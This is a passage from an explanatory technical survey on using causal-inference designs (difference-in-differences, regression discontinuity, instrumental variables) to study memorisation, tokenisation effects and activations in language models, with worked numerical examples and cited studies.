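The estimates look like memorisation followed by forgetting. The two groups also moved together before the training, so checking earlier trends would not reveal the problem. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometric literature, repeats Kahn-Lang and Lang's example of the same error. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but it would be wrong to attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs.

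With many batches, an analyst has some chance of noticing that a newly learned skill has been mistaken for memorisation. Real memorisation of a batch starts when the model trains on it, so the starting checkpoint differs between batches. A skill learned at checkpoint 3 improves the model's performance on all the Python batches at that checkpoint, including those it hasn't trained on yet, where the improvement appears as an effect before the treatment. This check doesn't work if the data are ordered so that each kind of text comes up only once.

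### Activations whose coordinates move

The log-probability of a text has the same definition at every checkpoint, but a measurement inside the network may change meaning during training. Researchers often score an activation by projecting it onto a fixed direction, such as a probe's direction for positive sentiment. The score can change because the activation holds different information, because all activation vectors have become longer, or because the direction has come to represent something else.

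Parallel trends can fail simply because activations grow during training. Suppose trained texts score 3 on average along a direction and held-out texts score 1, and every activation doubles in length by the next checkpoint. The scores become 6 and 2, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 even if training on the texts did nothing. The doubling may not affect the model's behavior, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to each component. Dividing every activation by its length would remove the spurious effect, but the outcome would then measure the activation's direction instead of its size along an axis. This is a different estimand and needs its own argument for parallel trends.

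A change of direction is harder to correct. Suppose the network represents sentiment along one direction at the first checkpoint and along another, 60 degrees away, at the second. The projection onto the old direction halves, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If trained texts scored 4 and held-out texts scored 2 at the first checkpoint, they score 2 and 1 at the second. The difference-in-differences estimate is then −2 − (−1) = −1, even though the activations contain as much information about sentiment as before.

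Such a shift can occur even when the network's behaviour is stable. If we rotate all the activations in a layer and adjust the weights applied to them to undo the rotation, the network's output does not change. The network could in principle drift through many such equivalent versions during training.

Analysts can train a new probe at every checkpoint and use its accuracy as the outcome, though this does not show whether the network still uses the property in the same way. They can also use texts outside both groups to find the rotation that best maps later activations onto earlier ones, then measure everything in the earlier coordinates. This works only if the network still represents those texts in the same way apart from the rotation, which is close to what the analyst wanted to find out.

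An even weaker design would treat the layers of one trained network as dates. It might compare how activations change from layer 5 to layer 6 in texts with and without some property. All texts pass through layer 6, so the treatment has to be the property itself, which is present in the input from the start. Layer 5's activations already reflect it, so there is no untreated "before". Parallel trends would also require layer 6 to change the activations of both groups of texts equally if the property were absent, but layers process different inputs differently. Comparing checkpoints at least keeps the architecture and text the same. Editing layer 6 would also answer the question more directly.

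### Earlier copies of a text

The no-anticipation assumption fails if the model has already trained on a copy of the text. Web data contain many near-copies, such as reposted articles and standard licence terms, and a model that trained on a near-copy 10,000 steps earlier may already have learned most of the text.

In the running example, the trained texts started 5 nats ahead of the held-out texts. Suppose this lead came entirely from earlier near-copies, and that only 1 nat of it would have remained at the second checkpoint without training on the texts themselves. Without the early copies or the training, the trained texts would have gone from −405 to −393, so the combined effect of the two is −380 − (−393) = 13 nats. With the early copies alone, they would have reached −392, so the training itself added 12 nats. Difference-in-differences gives 8 nats, which matches neither effect. A simple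 comparison of the two groups after training gives 13 nats, the correct combined effect.

If the analyst knows when the first copy appeared, they can use the last checkpoint before that as the baseline. The estimate then covers all the copies together. Paraphrased or translated copies are difficult to find because software that looks for shared strings of words will miss them.

Near-copies of some held-out texts also affect the control group if the model trains on them between the two checkpoints. Those held-out texts are then no longer untreated, so their gains are too large and the estimated treatment effect is too small. This is a risk when developers remove duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set, as in the data that Lesci and colleagues used.

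### Interference through shared weights

Training on one text can change a model's predictions on another, even if the two have no wording in common, because the model uses the same weights for both. Suppose the trained batch in the running example also lifted every untrained text by 3 nats. The held-out gain of 12 nats then consists of 9 from the rest of the training data and 3 from this batch.

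The score a text would have reached without being trained on depends on what else the developer leaves out. With the full batch in training, the text gains 20 nats. If the developer withholds the whole batch, it gains only 9, so the effect is 20 − 9 = 11. If the developer withholds just this text, the rest of the batch still lifts it by about 3 nats, so it gains 12 and the effect is 20 − 12 = 8. Both effects are correct, so the estimand has to specify which texts are withheld. An author who asks what training on a single article did needs the 8, while a developer deciding whether to drop an entire source needs the 11.

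Difference-in-differences gives 8 here only because the batch helps its own members exactly as much as it helps the held-out texts. Texts in a batch from one source probably resemble each other more than they resemble the controls. If the rest of the batch would have lifted a withheld member by 5 nats instead of 3, it would have gained 14, and the effect of withholding it alone would be 6. The estimate of 8 would then be too high for that question and too low for the other. Such spillovers can be large, as they were for the held-out arXiv papers in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

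In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that interference has received too little attention in studies of this kind. They compare several less expensive substitutes for the ideal experiment, which would train many large models with and without some change and compare the averages. In a single-run design, researchers train or obtain one model and treat parts of its data as separate units, for instance by comparing documents inside and outside the training set. König and colleagues assess such designs by four types of validity adapted from the social sciences.

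| Type of validity | General question | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given a finite sample? | Would other texts from the same sources also give about 8 nats? |
| Internal | Is the estimated quantity a causal effect? | Would the trained texts have gained 12 nats anyway? |
| External | Does the effect hold for the case of interest? | Does the average apply to a particular text, or to a larger model? |
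| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome match the concepts in the research question? | Is a gain in log-probability what people mean by memorisation? |

Single-run designs can have high statistical validity because one run contains an enormous number of documents. König and colleagues see the main threats as those to internal validity, from interference and differences between the groups, and to external validity, because we can infer little about any one document from an average over many. They set aside doubts about the choice of outcome, which would also affect the ideal experiment.

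Some experiments insert random test documents, sometimes called canaries, into training. Random insertion removes systematic differences between inserted and withheld canaries, but it does not remove interference, because one canary can still change the model's score on another.

Alternatives to these designs have other weaknesses. For example, many privacy studies fine-tune a finished model on private data for several passes instead of including the data once in pretraining. König and colleagues cite evidence that this overestimates how much private information a model would leak, since repeated passes increase memorisation and models tend to forget texts that appeared only once, early in pretraining. Such studies lack construct validity because they measure the effect of a different treatment.

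### What a second difference would add to fine-tuning studies

Fine-tuning provides a direct view of interference inside a network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which compares a model before and after additional training on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the residual stream in the middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

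activation difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the base model

They then translated this average into tokens and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with cooking. The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only send prompts, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

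This is a single difference, and for one question it is sufficient. The base model does not change unless someone trains it, so there is no background improvement to subtract, and the difference is the effect of the whole fine-tuning run on those activations. It does not separate the effect of the subject matter from the effect of fine-tuning as such, which might shift activations in some general way whatever the data. For that, a researcher would need a second model, fine-tuned from the same base with the same settings on neutral text:

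(baking model − base) − (neutral model − base) = baking model − neutral model

The base model cancels out, so the second difference is a direct comparison of the two fine-tuned models. This comparison identifies the effect of the subject matter if the general shift is the same in both models. Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their base, so the coordinates probably move less than they do between distant pretraining checkpoints.

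Unrelated text would also be a poor control group within a single fine-tuned model, because the fine-tuning shifted activations on that text too. Subtracting the activation difference on unrelated text from the difference on cooking text would therefore remove the trace that the method detects. Removing the shift from the activations made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, so the interference had also affected the model's output. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly eliminated the shift.

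### Randomising the order

Random assignment addresses more of these problems than any other remedy. If researchers randomly choose which texts to train the model on and which to hold out, both groups contain the same mix of rare words and skills on average, so parallel trends holds on every scale. It also holds for any projection of the activations, but random assignment is not evidence of what the projection means at a later checkpoint.

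Shuffling the training data makes the batches comparable with each other, so an analyst can use texts due later in the run as controls for texts that came earlier. It is still weaker than random assignment, because it does not make a separate validation set comparable. The pool of control texts also shrinks as training proceeds and is empty by the end of the first pass. Measuring the memorisation that remains at the end of training, which is often what people want to know about, therefore still requires texts that the developer held out. Many developers also train in stages with different data, and shuffling only helps within a stage.

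Randomisation does not remove near-copies or spillovers. An experiment can randomise whole sources instead of single texts, which puts related texts in the same group. It then estimates something closer to the effect of withholding a source, usually less precisely, because it has fewer independent units.

### Tests and bounds

If randomisation is not possible, analysts usually check whether the groups moved together before the treatment. In a network, this means repeating the calculation on two checkpoints from before the model trained on the batch, where the estimate should be zero. In Lesci and colleagues' set-up, texts the model trained on in the first thousand steps have only one earlier measurement, from the untrained model. The check needs two, so it cannot be run for the period when models usually improve fastest.

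Where the test is available, passing it can be weak evidence of parallel trends. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth ran simulations based on the 12 papers in three leading economics journals that used such tests and had suitable data and estimates. In the worst case, a difference in trends that the test would detect only half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval then contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time.

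Roth explains the low power with a simple case. Suppose training has no effect, but the trained texts gain on the controls at a steady rate, and the analyst measures one change before training and one after it. Both changes reflect the same drift, so if they are equally noisy, they are equally likely to be statistically significant. If the pre-training test detects the drift half the time, the analyst will also find a false training effect half the time, rather than the intended 5%.

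Passing the test can even make the bias worse. If the trained texts' scores were already drifting steadily upward, the groups look parallel mainly when noise lowers those scores at the last checkpoint before training and hides the rise. That checkpoint is also the baseline for the estimate, so the low score inflates the measured gain. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 per cent of the time. Where the treatment had no effect, false positives became more common among the datasets that passed.

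Scoring more texts is easy, so statistical power should be less of a problem for language models than for a study of 50 US states. But a very precise test will almost always find some difference, so the analyst also needs to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a way to test this. The researcher chooses a difference small enough to ignore, then assumes the true difference is at least that large unless the data provide evidence that it is smaller.

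Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do not require exactly parallel trends and instead ask how far the trends could diverge before a conclusion fails. One of their bounds limits the divergence after treatment to M times the largest divergence between consecutive periods before it. Suppose the trained texts in the running example gained 2 nats more than the held-out texts between two earlier checkpoints. With M = 1, the bias is at most 2 nats in either direction, and the effect lies between 6 and 10. With M = 4, the range is 0 to 16. So the finding that training helped holds as long as the later divergence is less than four times the earlier one. These ranges ignore sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for.

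Their other main bound applies when the groups diverge smoothly. If the trained texts' extra 2 nats per checkpoint continued, the effect would be 8 − 2 = 6 nats. Allowing the rate to change by up to 1 nat gives a range of 5 to 7.

Both kinds of bound widen with time. Under M = 1, the groups can drift apart by 2 more nats at every checkpoint, so an estimate of 8 nats four checkpoints after training is compatible with no effect. Estimates of what a model still remembers at the end of a long run would be informative only if the earlier differences were much smaller.

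The first bound also fails when learning is abrupt. In the bracket example, the groups did not diverge before training, so any multiple of the earlier divergence is zero and the bound allows no error in the false estimate of 10 nats. Liu (2025) notes in *Synthetic Parallel Trends* that trends can be parallel before a treatment but not after it, so the paper uses a different assumption, that some fixed weighted average of several control groups moves in parallel with the treated group throughout. Any weights that reproduce the treated group's earlier path are allowed, which gives a range of effects. If one held-out group gained 10 nats, another gained 15, and every weighted average of the two fitted the earlier checkpoints, a gain of 20 in the trained group would imply an effect between 5 and 10. The range covers the true effect in the bracket example only if one of the control groups benefits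 from the skill when the Python texts do. A varied set of held-out texts makes that more likely.

### Matching before differencing

Analysts can also match each trained text with a similar held-out text before calculating the differences. Ham and Miratrix find that matching on properties such as length and source generally reduces bias. Matching on the earlier score is riskier. In the running example, it would select held-out texts that scored −400 at the first checkpoint, 5 nats above their group's average. Part of this difference is a fluctuation at that checkpoint. If 80 per cent of it lasts, the selected texts will be only 4 nats above average later on, so they gain 11 nats instead of 12. Matching therefore raises the estimate from the correct 8 nats to 9.

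The same matching can help when parallel trends would not hold without it. In the rare-token example at the start of this section, the true effect was 10 and the unmatched estimate was 8. If 80 per cent of the lead again lasts, matching on the earlier score selects held-out texts with fewer rare tokens and gives an estimate of 10.6. Matching introduces a small error but removes most of a larger one. Ham and Miratrix therefore advise comparing how reliably the earlier score reflects the hidden properties with how badly parallel trends fails. Using scores from several earlier checkpoints improves that reliability.

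Ge and Ham (2026), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, show that matching on observed properties can also make an estimate noisier, because it discards controls. In their model, matching on earlier scores as well always brings the variance back down. Discarding controls adds less noise when the pool of held-out texts is large, but a large pool does not help if none of its texts are like the trained ones.

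## What can the cutoff of a tokeniser's vocabulary reveal?

Regression discontinuity uses a known rule that decides who receives a treatment, and it does not depend on two groups changing at the same rate. The textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* traces the design to 1960, when Thistlethwaite and Campbell studied a merit award given to students who scored above a cutoff on a test. Award winners were stronger students on average, so comparing all of them with everyone else would overstate the benefit of the award. But students just above the cutoff closely resemble students just below it, so a sudden difference in later results at the cutoff is probably due to the award.

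*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to the vocabulary of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A cutoff determines which strings of characters a language model handles as a single token, and the paper estimates how handling a string this way affects the model's predictions.

### Comparing cases near a cutoff

The test score in the merit award study is the running variable, the quantity that the rule compares with the cutoff. In a sharp design, as *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines it, the running variable fully determines who receives the treatment. The estimate is the jump in the average outcome:

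effect at the cutoff = average outcome just on the treated side − average outcome just on the untreated side

The main assumption is continuity, meaning that the average potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), change smoothly as the running variable crosses the cutoff. The groups on either side may still differ greatly away from the cutoff. Continuity fails if something else changes at the same score, such as when a school also uses the cutoff to assign students to classes. It can also fail if students can control exactly which side they fall on. Auerbach, Cai and Rafi (2024), in *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers*, note that researchers don't have to assume random assignment near the cutoff, because it follows from people's imperfect control over their scores.

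The design estimates a local effect, which applies only to cases at the cutoff, so it does not show what the award did for the best students.

Few cases lie exactly at the cutoff, so researchers usually fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. They use only cases within a certain distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth leaves few cases and a noisy estimate, while a wide one relies more on the lines matching the true trend.

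### How a tokeniser ranks candidate subwords

A tokeniser might represent "hello" as one token or as two, "he" and "llo", depending on which subwords are in its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common method for building a vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a collection of text, adding each merged pair as a new subword. WordPiece instead ranks pairs by their count divided by the product of their two parts' counts, which favours parts that mostly occur together. Both methods stop after K merges. Running them past K shows which subwords would have been added next, so a subword's position in the merge order is a running variable and K is the cutoff.

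The outcome is the log-probability that a trained model assigns to a subword's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they appear. Y(1) is this average if the vocabulary includes the subword, and Y(0) is the average if it does not. The estimand is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) for subwords at the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues call this effect "tokenisation bias", where "bias" means the tokeniser's influence on the model, not an error in the estimate.

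The model has to make at least two predictions to produce an excluded string. If "hello" is split into "he" and "llo", its probability is approximately P("he") × P("llo" after "he"). A perfect model would give the string the same probability whether it was one token or several, so the effect would be zero. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an untrained model that assigns every token the same probability would give a string 1/32,000 as a single token and (1/32,000)² as a pair, so the effect would be log 32,000, or about 10.4 nats.

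Comparing all included subwords with all excluded ones would give a biased estimate, because tokenisers select subwords for properties such as frequency. A model would probably predict "hello" better than "appoggiatura" even if its tokeniser split both. Retraining models without "hello" in the vocabulary would be expensive and, as with memorisation, the results would apply to a family of models rather than to one model.

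Lesci and colleagues therefore fitted the following regression to subwords near the cutoff:

average log-probability = α + β × rank / 1,000 + ψ × (1 if included, 0 if excluded) + error

Here β accounts for a gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. Suppose inclusion adds 3 nats and log-probabilities fall by 0.2 nats per 1,000 ranks as strings become rarer. Comparing the average log-probabilities of the 5,000 subwords on each side would give 4 nats, because the two groups' average ranks are 5,000 apart, which adds 5 × 0.2 = 1. With 500 subwords on each side, the estimate would be 3.1, but the standard error would be about three times as large. If the decline is a straight line, the regression gives 3 on average with either window.

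### How large the effect was

This analysis requires the list of subwords that a tokeniser would have added next, which developers rarely publish. Lesci and colleagues therefore trained their own models, mostly on MiniPile, a collection of one million documents. Their default model had 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They used a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff and measured the outcomes on 10,000 validation documents.

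With a BPE vocabulary of 32,000, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for included strings and −10.60 for excluded ones. The difference is 2.88 nats, so inclusion made a string more than 17 times as probable. Other tokenisers gave these estimates for the same model size:

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Effect in nats |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | about 8,000 | 1.05 |
| BPE | 32,000 | 2.88 |
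| BPE | 128,000 | 2.81 |
| WordPiece | 32,000 | 2.51 |
| Hybrid of the two | 32,000 | 3.14 |

The factor of 17 depends on averaging log-probabilities, which gives a lot of weight to contexts where the model assigns a string very low probability. When Lesci and colleagues used each string's median across contexts instead, the effect of inclusion in the 32,000-subword BPE model was 1.52 nats, a factor of about 4.6. Included strings also had much less variable log-probabilities, so part of the average effect probably comes from contexts where the model predicts split strings especially badly.

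The effect was smaller in larger models. It was around 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7) in a model with 850 million parameters, and similar in one with 340 million. A perfect model would show no effect, but in the default model the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew. It did not appear to shrink with further training in the larger models either. These models are all much smaller than current commercial ones, so we cannot tell from the results whether the effect levels off near 1 nat or continues to fall with scale.

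Lesci and colleagues varied the window and found that estimates were unstable below about 500 subwords and stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting more flexible curves instead of a straight line gave similar estimates. These checks make it less likely that a badly fitted trend produced the jump. Every experiment used the same random seed, so the checks do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs. That is acceptable for a claim about one model, but small differences between tokenisers, such as that between 2.88 and 2.51 nats, could be due to chance.

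### Is the cutoff arbitrary?

Continuity is easier to defend here than in many studies of people. Lesci and colleagues built one ranking of 320,000 subwords and cut it off at different points, so the choice of K could not have changed the order. Unlike people, subwords also cannot change their own rank to get past the cutoff. Even if a developer chose K to maximise a model's overall performance, that performance would hardly depend on the few subwords next to the cutoff.

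A placebo test could check the assumption further. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 treats the strings on both sides of rank 32,000 as single tokens, so its log-probabilities should not jump there. Lesci and colleagues released their models and rankings, so this test requires no new training.

Ranks are whole numbers, so there is no limit to take as they approach K. This matters little in practice because the window contains thousands of ranks. Lesci and colleagues suggest the merging score, such as the pair's frequency, as an alternative running variable.

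### When one subword affects another

Including one subword in the vocabulary can affect the model's predictions of others. If "hello" becomes a single token, "he" and "llo" occur less often as separate tokens in training. The model also uses the same weights for all strings. Lesci and colleagues excluded subwords that were part of larger ones in the vocabulary, which removes the most obvious overlap but not every indirect influence.

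Auerbach and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of treating one unit from the total effect of treating all of them. Suppose including a string in the vocabulary raises its log-probability by 3 nats, but including all its related strings lowers it by 0.5. The direct effect is then 3 nats and the total effect is 2.5. If strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary have equally many related strings included, the spillover cancels out and the jump at the cutoff is 3. If the related strings of included strings are all included and those of excluded strings are all excluded, the jump is 2.5.

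In their model, units affect others with similar values of the running variable. The design estimates the direct effect if this influence reaches much further than the bandwidth, and the total effect if its reach is much shorter. If the two distances are similar, the result is a mixture that is hard to interpret. Related strings such as "play" and "plays" need not have similar ranks, so the tokeniser study is probably closer to measuring a direct effect. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (2024) takes a more general approach, defining a unit's treatment by its own score and the scores of the units that affect it. To apply this approach to the tokeniser study, an analyst would need to know which strings affect each other.

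Lesci and colleagues suggest that a positive effect would indicate that a larger vocabulary could improve a model's predictions. But the jump measures the gain for strings at the cutoff, while enlarging the vocabulary also changes predictions for other strings and adds parameters. A large gain on rare strings may hardly change average performance.

### What the estimate says about common words

The local effect applies to strings near the end of the vocabulary, which are rarer than most others. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the effect can be extrapolated beyond the window because the fitted trend in log-probability is almost flat. This trend is weak support for applying the effect to common words, because the data contain only Y(1) for included strings, and a flat trend in Y(1) does not show how well the model would predict the same strings if the tokeniser split them.

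Lesci and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is smaller for common strings. With a vocabulary of about 8,000, the strings at the cutoff are more frequent, and the effect was 1.05 nats instead of 2.88. They think this may be because the model gets more practice at predicting frequent strings even when they are split. The comparison involves different models, so it does not isolate the effect of frequency, but it gives no reason to expect an effect of 2.88 nats for a word like "the".

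### What a claim about representations would need

As in the memorisation studies, the outcome is a probability at the model's output, so a jump does not show how the model represents a word. A researcher could use a probe's score as the outcome, but the treatment changes the number of activations available to the probe, because at each layer an included word has one activation and a split word has at least two.

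If a tokeniser splits "hello" into "he" and "llo", a model that processes text from left to right has no information about "llo" in its activation at "he". A probe on the first token therefore puts split words at a disadvantage. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of Amharic and Hausa. It evaluates each tokeniser twice, once with the activation at a word's first token and once with the average activation over all its tokens. The difference between these two scores is the tokeniser's readout gain, and the difference between two tokenisers' gains is the part of their comparison due to the readout alone.

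Suppose a probe correctly identifies the part of speech of 90 per cent of included words at the cutoff. For excluded words, it is right 70 per cent of the time from the first token, 82 per cent from the average of the tokens and 88 per cent from the last token. The estimated effect of inclusion is then 20, 8 or 2 percentage points. The researcher would have to justify the choice of outcome and assume continuity for it. They would still need to edit the activations to show that later layers use the information. No published study appears to have applied regression discontinuity to a transformer's activations in this way.

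Researchers can also design tokenisers to test a specific explanation. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) used altered datasets and tokenisers to investigate why models encode information about the characters in their tokens. On one altered dataset, where the researchers expected an accuracy of about 50 per cent, the BPE setting reached 58.2 per cent. They concluded that BPE's segmentation of text contributes to this information independently of linguistic properties. Such experiments can include strings far from a cutoff, but they require training new models.

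### Spiking thresholds

Regression discontinuity applies more directly to simulated networks of biological neurons. Such a neuron accumulates input and sends a spike, an all-or-nothing signal, when its voltage reaches a threshold. In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, Lansdell and Kording (2023) used this threshold to estimate how a neuron's spikes affect a reward that depends on the whole network. Comparing all periods with and without a spike is misleading, because neurons receive correlated inputs and other neurons may have caused the reward.

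Their running variable is the neuron's maximum input drive during a short period. They calculate the drive without resetting it after a spike, which allows them to distinguish inputs that barely caused a spike from much stronger ones. The simplest version of their estimator is

effect of a spike = average reward when the drive was just above the threshold − average reward when it was just below

In simulations with two neurons, a wide window gave nearly the same biased answer as comparing all periods, while a narrow one removed most of the bias but gave noisier estimates. Fitting a line on each side made wider windows usable. In larger networks, the error of the simple comparison grew by three orders of magnitude as the neurons' noise became more correlated, while that of the discontinuity estimate stayed roughly constant except at a correlation of 0.99. The simple comparison was more accurate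 when there was little confounding.

Lansdell and Kording propose that the brain could use this estimate as part of a learning rule. Their simulations show that the rule can work, but not that real neurons follow it. The rule predicts that connections should stop changing when the input is far above the threshold, whereas many models of voltage-dependent learning predict that they strengthen.

In *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019) built on an earlier version of this work to train an artificial network. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the input forwards. To do the same, a brain would need separate feedback connections with matching weights. Guerguiev and colleagues simulated spiking neurons and used the size of the jump at the threshold to estimate how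 each neuron's spikes affected the neurons it fed into. They set the feedback weights from these estimates, then copied the weights into an ordinary image-recognition network.

This experiment tests whether the design recovers real connections, because the true forward weights are known. The estimated feedback weights matched the sign of the forward weights more often than those from two alternative methods, and they approximated the size of the forward weights. The image network learned about as well as it did with backpropagation. But Guerguiev and colleagues added to the natural activity by stimulating a random fifth of the neurons in a layer, choosing a new set every 100 milliseconds. This reduced the correlations that make causal estimates difficult.

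### Thresholds in current artificial networks

Most artificial neurons do not have an abrupt threshold. A common type outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its output rises from zero without a jump at the cutoff.

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to what the design needs. These models have many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the points where two experts tie for the last available place. Almost identical inputs on either side of such a tie can use different experts and produce substantially different outputs. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router with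 an explicit cutoff, which sends a token to an expert if the token's score for that expert exceeds the expert's threshold.

A regression discontinuity study could use the score as the running variable and the model's later prediction as the outcome. The treatment would depend on the kind of router, since crossing a threshold adds an expert and crossing a tie replaces one expert with another. No published study appears to have used either cutoff to estimate an expert's effect.

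Researchers instead change the routing or the experts directly. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the router's choice in the final expert layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled alternatives that required equal computation. On difficult tokens, the best alternative gave the actual next token a much higher probability. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) removed one expert from a model completing the sentence "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", and the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. Such edits also work for tokens far from any cutoff, so regression discontinuity is less necessary. Its remaining advantage is that it compares only activations from natural inputs.

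Some tools for studying networks also have thresholds. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of many features, and the version in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. Because this threshold is part of the autoencoder, the original network runs the same way on both sides of it. A comparison at the threshold should therefore show no jump in the network's output unless the researcher feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network.

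## Can an instrumental variable isolate the effect of one activation?

Regression discontinuity needs a cutoff, and most activations do not have one. A more general option is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which affects the cause but is unrelated to the confounders. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, cite the economist David Card's study of how education affects earnings. Ability and family background influence both, so simply comparing people with more and less education is misleading. Card's instrument was how close people lived to a college, which affects how much education they get but has no obvious direct effect on their earnings.

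### Four assumptions and a ratio

Suppose researchers offer a randomly chosen half of their documents to a developer as training data. The developer's quality filter rejects some of these, and its web crawl finds some of the other half anyway. Comparing the documents in the training set with the rest would mix the effect of training with the effect of whatever the filter selects for. Comparing offered with unoffered documents avoids this. In this invented example, the outcome is again the average log-probability of a document after training:

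| | Offered | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the training set | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Average log-probability | −390 | −394 | 4 nats |

The offer put an extra 50 per cent of documents into training. If it made no other difference, the whole gain of 4 nats comes from those documents, so training raised their log-probability by 4 / 0.5 = 8 nats on average. This calculation is the Wald ratio:

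effect = difference in average outcome / difference in average treatment

Both differences are between units with the instrument switched on (Z = 1) and off (Z = 0). Jiang, Chen and Ding (2023), in *An instrumental variable method for point processes*, review the conditions under which the ratio is a causal effect:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment, so the denominator is not zero.
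- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the units' potential outcomes and to how they respond to it. A random offer ensures this.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Monotonicity: the instrument does not push any unit away from the treatment. Here, no document gets into training only if the researchers don't offer it.

Under monotonicity, the example contains three kinds of document. Twenty per cent get in regardless, 30 per cent stay out regardless, and 50 per cent get in only if offered. Economists call this last group compliers. By exclusion, the offer makes no difference to the first two groups, so

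difference in average outcome = 0.5 × average effect on compliers

Dividing by 0.5 gives the effect on compliers. This effect may not apply to documents that the crawl would always find or the filter would always reject.

*IV Co-Scientist* (2026) points out that researchers can use data to check whether an instrument is relevant, but have to use theory, knowledge of the field or a natural experiment to argue for independence and exclusion.

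Activations take many values, so the usual version for them is linear. If Y = βA + γU, where U is the confounder, then

Cov(Z, Y) = β Cov(Z, A) + γ Cov(Z, U)

Independence makes the last term zero, so β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, A). When Z takes only two values, this is the Wald ratio.

Two-stage least squares reaches the same number through two regressions. The first predicts A from Z, giving Â = a + πZ with π = Cov(Z, A) / Var(Z). The second regresses Y on Â instead of A, and its slope is

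Cov(Â, Y) / Var(Â) = π Cov(Z, Y) / (π² Var(Z)) = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, A)

The first stage keeps only the part of A that the instrument accounts for, and that part is unrelated to U. Unlike the plain ratio, the regressions can include several instruments and control variables.

### A nudge upstream of the activation

In the toy network from the first section, A = U + V and Y = A + 2U. Regressing Y on A gives a slope of 2, although the effect of A is 1. The property V is a valid instrument because it is independent of the topic U and affects Y only through A. The instrumental variable estimate is Cov(V, Y) / Cov(V, A) = (1/4) / (1/4) = 1, which equals the true effect. A researcher studying a real network would rarely know of such a property.

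They could create an instrument by randomly adding a nudge to the network's computation somewhere before A. Suppose the nudge raises A by 1 but also adds 0.5 to the output by a route that does not include A. The output then rises by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the Wald ratio is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5. Randomising the nudge makes it independent of the topic, but does nothing to enforce exclusion. In general,

Wald ratio = effect of A + (effect of the nudge that bypasses A / effect of the nudge on A)

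A weak instrument magnifies the error. If the nudge raised A by only 0.1 and still added 0.5 by the other route, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, much further from the true effect of 1 than the regression slope of 2.

Such bypasses are normal in a transformer because of the residual stream. A small change added at layer 5 to alter a head in layer 10 also reaches the other heads, the feed-forward blocks and the final output. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, usually spreads even further. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes the common practice of adding the vector at every token position in the input.

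The effect of A can also differ between texts, which makes monotonicity important. Suppose a nudge raises A by 2 on half the texts, where the effect of A is 1, and lowers it by 1 on the other half, where the effect is 3. The average output changes by (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5, and the average activation changes by (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The ratio is −1, even though raising A raises the output on every text.

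A researcher studying a trained network can check these assumptions more thoroughly than an economist can. Running each text with and without the nudge shows whether A ever moves the wrong way. To test exclusion, the researcher can apply the nudge while holding A at its original value. In the toy network, the output still rises by 0.5, so the nudge also affects the output through a path that bypasses A. But a researcher who can hold A at a chosen value can also change A directly and measure its effect without an instrument.

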